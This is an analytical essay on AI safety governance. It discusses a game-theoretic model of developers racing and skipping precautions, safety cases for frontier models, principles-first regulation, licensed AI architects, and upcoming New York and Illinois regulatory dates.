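One published objection is that punishing every shortcut suits only some technologies. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used a mathematical model of two developers racing for a large prize. Each either takes precautions throughout or skips them and works *s* times as fast. A developer that skips them loses everything with probability *r*. The outcome depends on two boundaries:

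1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast, developers do better overall by skipping precautions when the risk, *r*, is below 33%, and they tend to choose safety without any pressure when it is above 78%. Punishment is useful only between those values, where each developer gains by being careless but both would do better if both were careful. Since regulators rarely know the risk in advance, a general penalty could hold back useful work. Han and colleagues found that voluntary pledges, with punishment only for those who break them, worked better.

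The model uses no data, and in it a disaster harms only the careless developer. If the disaster also killed bystanders, society would want precautions at risks much lower than 33%. The forecasts above also suggest a weakness in punishing only broken pledges, because developers can avoid punishment by pledging very little.

A second objection is that AI lacks the settled knowledge behind older safety rules. Anaesthetists knew that a loose breathing tube could kill and had a monitor that could detect it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes AI systems as new, general-purpose, poorly understood and lacking standard designs, all of which make specific rules hard to write. This is a good reason not to copy an older profession's rules, but a weaker reason to ignore how professions responded to them, because a deadline or a costly threshold can tempt people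 to get around a rule whatever they are building. Biologists also wrote their DNA rules before they understood the hazard. However, they could test whether their usual bacterium was dangerous, and there may be no comparably reassuring test for a model that can do thousands of things.

### Principles first, then rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules would soon go out of date. They recommend that regulators start with broad duties, such as making systems safe and secure, while closely monitoring how companies comply and urgently building their own expertise. Regulators would add more specific rules as knowledge improved.

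Schuett and colleagues' approach assumes that developers know most about safety, that their incentives differ from the public's, and that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge what companies do. The first two assumptions also held for banks under Basel II, but the third failed because supervisors could not tell when a loan model was too optimistic. If New York and Illinois adopt broad duties before they have staff who can challenge a company's answers, they will probably get well-written documents and little else. Schuett and colleagues evidently see this danger, since their proposal includes close oversight.

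### Safety cases

A safety case is one way to check compliance with a broad duty. The developer writes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An independent reviewer then looks for flaws before the company or regulator decides whether to go ahead. Regulators already use safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil installations.

Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case for an AI model might contain. The objective might be a less than one in ten million chance per year that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No company could show this from experience alone, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years without such an event. The company would instead argue that the model can't do certain dangerous things, and support this with tests, outside experts' attempts to make it misbehave, and a margin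 for later improvements.

The important change is that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system is considered unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure the model's autonomy. Under a safety case requirement, that gap would have counted against the release unless OpenAI could argue convincingly that it did not matter.

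Buhl and colleagues cite critics, including Therac-25 investigator Nancy Leveson, who argue that safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are very difficult to write or review. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents. Capture is another risk, since a reviewer who relies on subjective judgement has more room to do a company favours. However, companies may find it easier to lobby over a written rule than over each review. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more capable systems, so an honest safety case for one might conclude that the company should not release it.

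### A licensed AI architect

*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes a licensed profession of "AI Architects" who would have to sign off certain systems. An architect's legal duties would come before duties to the employer, and the company could not lawfully dismiss an architect for refusing to sign. A regulator could strike off an architect who signed carelessly, and injured people could claim against the architect's insurance. By the paper's count, Ireland has 229 regulated professions, of which 69 must carry such insurance. An earlier paper, *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, 2020), argued that a profession can update its code faster than a legislature can amend a law.

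Judging by the Texas licence, hardly anyone would apply for a voluntary version. Banning the sale of unsigned systems would solve that problem. Success could be measured by whether employers asked for the licence in job advertisements, as few ever did for chartered status when hiring British software engineers.

Other objections to the Texas licence still apply. The ACM doubted that any exam could identify people who would write safe software, and an AI architect would have even less agreed knowledge to rely on. One person may not be able to judge a model that hundreds of people and thousands of agents built. Companies might also look for the architect most willing to sign. Every Canadian province and territory reserves the title of software engineer, but regulators have struggled to control the work itself because it overlaps with ordinary software development. Insurance could create some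 of the pressure that anaesthetists felt, but no personal policy would cover a catastrophe.

### Dates to watch

| Date | What should happen | What would count against the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies form safety teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls | Auditors get the right to run their own tests on unreleased models |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's laws take effect, and large developers must have registered in New York | Developers publish stricter thresholds than their current ones |
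| 31 January 2027 | The six companies put minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | The standards include limits that a model could clearly fail |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's audit requirement begins, and New York's yearly reports become due | Auditors report serious breaches, or New York's totals include many incidents unknown to the public |

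The January 2027 standards will be the companies' own, agreed under the voluntary accord, and not federal standards.

New York's registration rule bars large developers from developing or operating a model in the state without a current disclosure statement, a precondition that Texas lacked. The statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it reveals little about safety. But the office can decide what other information to demand, and requesting test results would make the precondition much more useful.

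Congress could pass a federal law that replaces the state ones, as OpenAI has proposed, before these tests are complete. The same forecasts would then apply to the federal law, though a national regulator might find it easier to hire people who can check the companies' work.
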